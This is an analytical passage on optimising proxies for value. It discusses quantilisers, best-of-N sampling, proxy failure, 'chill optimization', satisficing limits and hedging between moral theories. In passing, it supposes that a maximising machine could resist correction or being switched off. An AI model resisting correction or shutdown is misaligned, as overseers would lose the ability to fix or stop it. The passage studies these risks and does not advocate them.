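Developers already use a method close to quantilising, called best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N answers to a question and a scoring program picks the one it rates highest. With ten answers, the model has ten chances to write something harmful, so the expected harm is at most ten times that of a single answer. A quantiliser with q at 0.1 has the same limit.

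*Whether or Where?* (2026) separates three questions about choosing the highest-scoring of N answers: whether the true quality of the chosen answer can start to fall as N grows, where it does so, and how fast. It shows that the effect of one more answer depends almost entirely on a narrow part of the ranking, near the top 1/N. With 100 answers, for example, another one helps if higher-scoring answers really are better around the top 1%. Developers who want to know when to stop adding answers should therefore test that part of the ranking.

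Stopping a search early may not lose much. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) calculates how good the best of N answers could be if the scoring program made no mistakes and quality followed a normal distribution. The gain grows only about as fast as the square root of log N, so the best of 1,000 answers is about 0.7 standard deviations better than the best of 100. The paper also argues for "pessimistic" selection, which lowers an answer's score when that score is uncertain. A sophisticated maximiser would do something like this anyway, for the same reason that she shrinks her estimates.

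The same idea appears in training. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) scores each answer based on how it ranks among those the original model would give. At one setting, training makes only the top 23% of answers more likely, and stricter settings narrow this to the top 5% or 1%. By the standard formula for this kind of training, a model that learned perfectly at the first setting would give no answer more than about ten times as often as before, so its limit on harm would be nearly the same as that of a quantiliser with q at 0.1. Real training is never perfect, so this limit is only approximate.

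*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* also suggests that when people discover a mistake in a machine's values, they may find a quantiliser easier to redirect than a maximiser, which could resist correction. Quantilising does not help if the original model's ordinary answers are harmful.

### Repairing the measure

Neth discusses several ways to avoid proxy failure, and finds problems with all of them. One is to stop writing utility functions down. A theorem shows that if a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, she chooses as if she were maximising some utility function. One axiom is that if she prefers a to b and b to c, she also prefers a to c. So the council could perhaps just keep its preferences consistent, without specifying a utility function. Neth objects that consistency rules out very little. The robot that maximises only happiness is consistent, and so is a machine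 whose goal is to kill everyone. A naive maximiser can already satisfy the axioms, so satisfying them doesn't stop her from maximising naively. Another option is for a machine to learn the council's preferences, but Neth thinks this is no easier than constructing a good proxy.

People can also change the measure as they go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that a robot can reach the best feasible state if its proxy always tracks both the feature that currently adds the most value for the resources it uses and the feature that adds the least. In the model with happiness and beauty, suppose the robot has reached 4 units of happiness and 2 of beauty. A small amount of extra resources would then add four times as much value if used for beauty as it would if used for happiness, so the robot should shift resources back towards beauty. But the designer left beauty out of the proxy because she couldn't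 measure it. The method requires her to measure every feature and its effect on true value, and to hold all the other features constant, as Neth points out, and she would hardly need a proxy if she could do all this.

Neth still thinks changing the measure is sometimes right. When an AI system passes a test of intelligence, critics who reply that the test wasn't good enough are often accused of moving the goalposts. Neth defends them, because a test is a proxy for intelligence and people learn its faults by seeing what passes it.

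A designer might use several measures at once and require good results on all of them. This can catch errors that affect only one measure. The school that leaked its exam paper, for example, would probably have done badly on an unannounced inspection. Neth objects that the measures can still all miss the same thing: if nobody knows how to test kindness, none of five different exams will measure it.

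The most promising remedy seems to be what Neth calls "chill optimization", which means maximising a proxy until things start to get worse, then stopping to look for a better one. The designer only has to notice whether true value is rising or falling, not measure it. Neth finds this plausible for public policy, but a decline can be hard to see and may come late, as with the spruce forests, which looked like a success for eighty years. A decline can also have another cause, such as a natural disaster, in which case the designer might abandon a proxy that was helping. A machine may also resist being switched off, though Neth thinks that problem is easier to solve than finding the perfect proxy.

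A sophisticated maximiser would use several measures and watch for signs of trouble, because both help her see how well she is doing. She can do both without valuing anything new.

### Keeping many things within limits

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) describes the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's view that achieving a goal means keeping many connected variables within desirable limits, rather than maximising a single quantity. A body, for example, needs enough warmth, water and sugar but is harmed by too much of any of them.

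Heylighen argues that nobody could write down a complete utility function. A shopper may care about price, safety, beauty, reliability and many other things, and can't say exactly how much of one they would give up for another. These factors also interact, so the number of combinations soon exceeds what any computer could examine.

Even a rough limit can recover most of the value lost by maximising happiness alone. Suppose the designer tells the robot to maximise happiness but never to let beauty fall below 3. It ends with about 3.58 units of happiness and 3 of beauty, for a value of about 6.58. The best possible state is worth 6.64, and the robot with no limit ended at 4.25. A limit of 2 would still give 6. The designer has to be able to tell when beauty is too low, but doesn't need to know its exact worth.

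*Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (2026) develops a scheme of this kind from the work of the economist Reinhard Selten. An agent has a target for each of several goals. When some plan meets every target and there is room to do better, the agent raises the target for the most urgent goal. It stops when no target can rise further. Each goal also has a floor, and the agent rejects any plan that falls below it. More common methods instead subtract a penalty, which a large enough gain on another goal could outweigh.

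Anything without a limit can still fall to its minimum, and listing everything that needs a limit is just as hard because of the number of combinations Heylighen describes. Limits may also conflict. If a drought leaves too little water for both the clinic and the farms, the council has to decide which limit to break, and must again weigh one good against another. A machine that tries to maximise the certainty that everything stays within limits is also a maximiser, like the one that kept refilling the cauldron.

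A sophisticated hedonist would adopt limits that protect what happiness depends on, but would drop any that stopped being useful. If the council wants beauty above 3 even when this makes people less happy, it has become pluralist. If it also sees no reason to seek more once everything is within limits, it has given up maximising.

### Dividing effort between values

Someone who is unsure which values are right can hedge by giving something to each. Suppose a designer thinks there is an 80% chance that only happiness matters and a 20% chance that only beauty does. In the model where each extra unit takes twice as many resources as the last, maximising happiness alone gives 4.25 units of it, for an expected value of 0.8 × 4.25 = 3.4. The highest expected value comes from 4 units of happiness and 2 of beauty, which give 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.6. Compared with maximising happiness alone, she loses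 just a quarter of a unit if only happiness matters and gains two if only beauty does.

This works because the last units of happiness use so many resources. If every unit took the same amount and she had enough for five, she would maximise expected value by putting everything into happiness, because each unit moved to beauty would lose 0.8 and gain 0.2.

If she wants to hedge even then, she could treat dividing her resources as a bargain between the two values, much as Neth does with the features of a good world. Under a weighted version of the bargaining solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, she would choose the split that maximises x⁰·⁸ × y⁰·², where x is happiness and y is beauty. This gives four units to happiness and one to beauty.

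Bargaining also limits the influence of extreme views. Suppose a designer gives a 1% chance to a theory on which hedonium is worth a thousand times as much as anything else. That theory dominates her expected value, since 0.01 × 1,000 is 10. In a bargain, it would get about 1% of her resources. But she needs a justification for the bargain other than its expected value. Even to calculate an expected value, she has to say how much a unit of happiness on one theory is worth in units of beauty on another, and it isn't clear that there is an answer.

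Even a sophisticated hedonist has no reason to hedge between values if she is certain that only happiness matters. Someone less certain could accept Bostrom's proposal to keep the Milky Way free of hedonium. She would give up very little if hedonism is true, and the galaxy would still have people with friends and knowledge if it is false.
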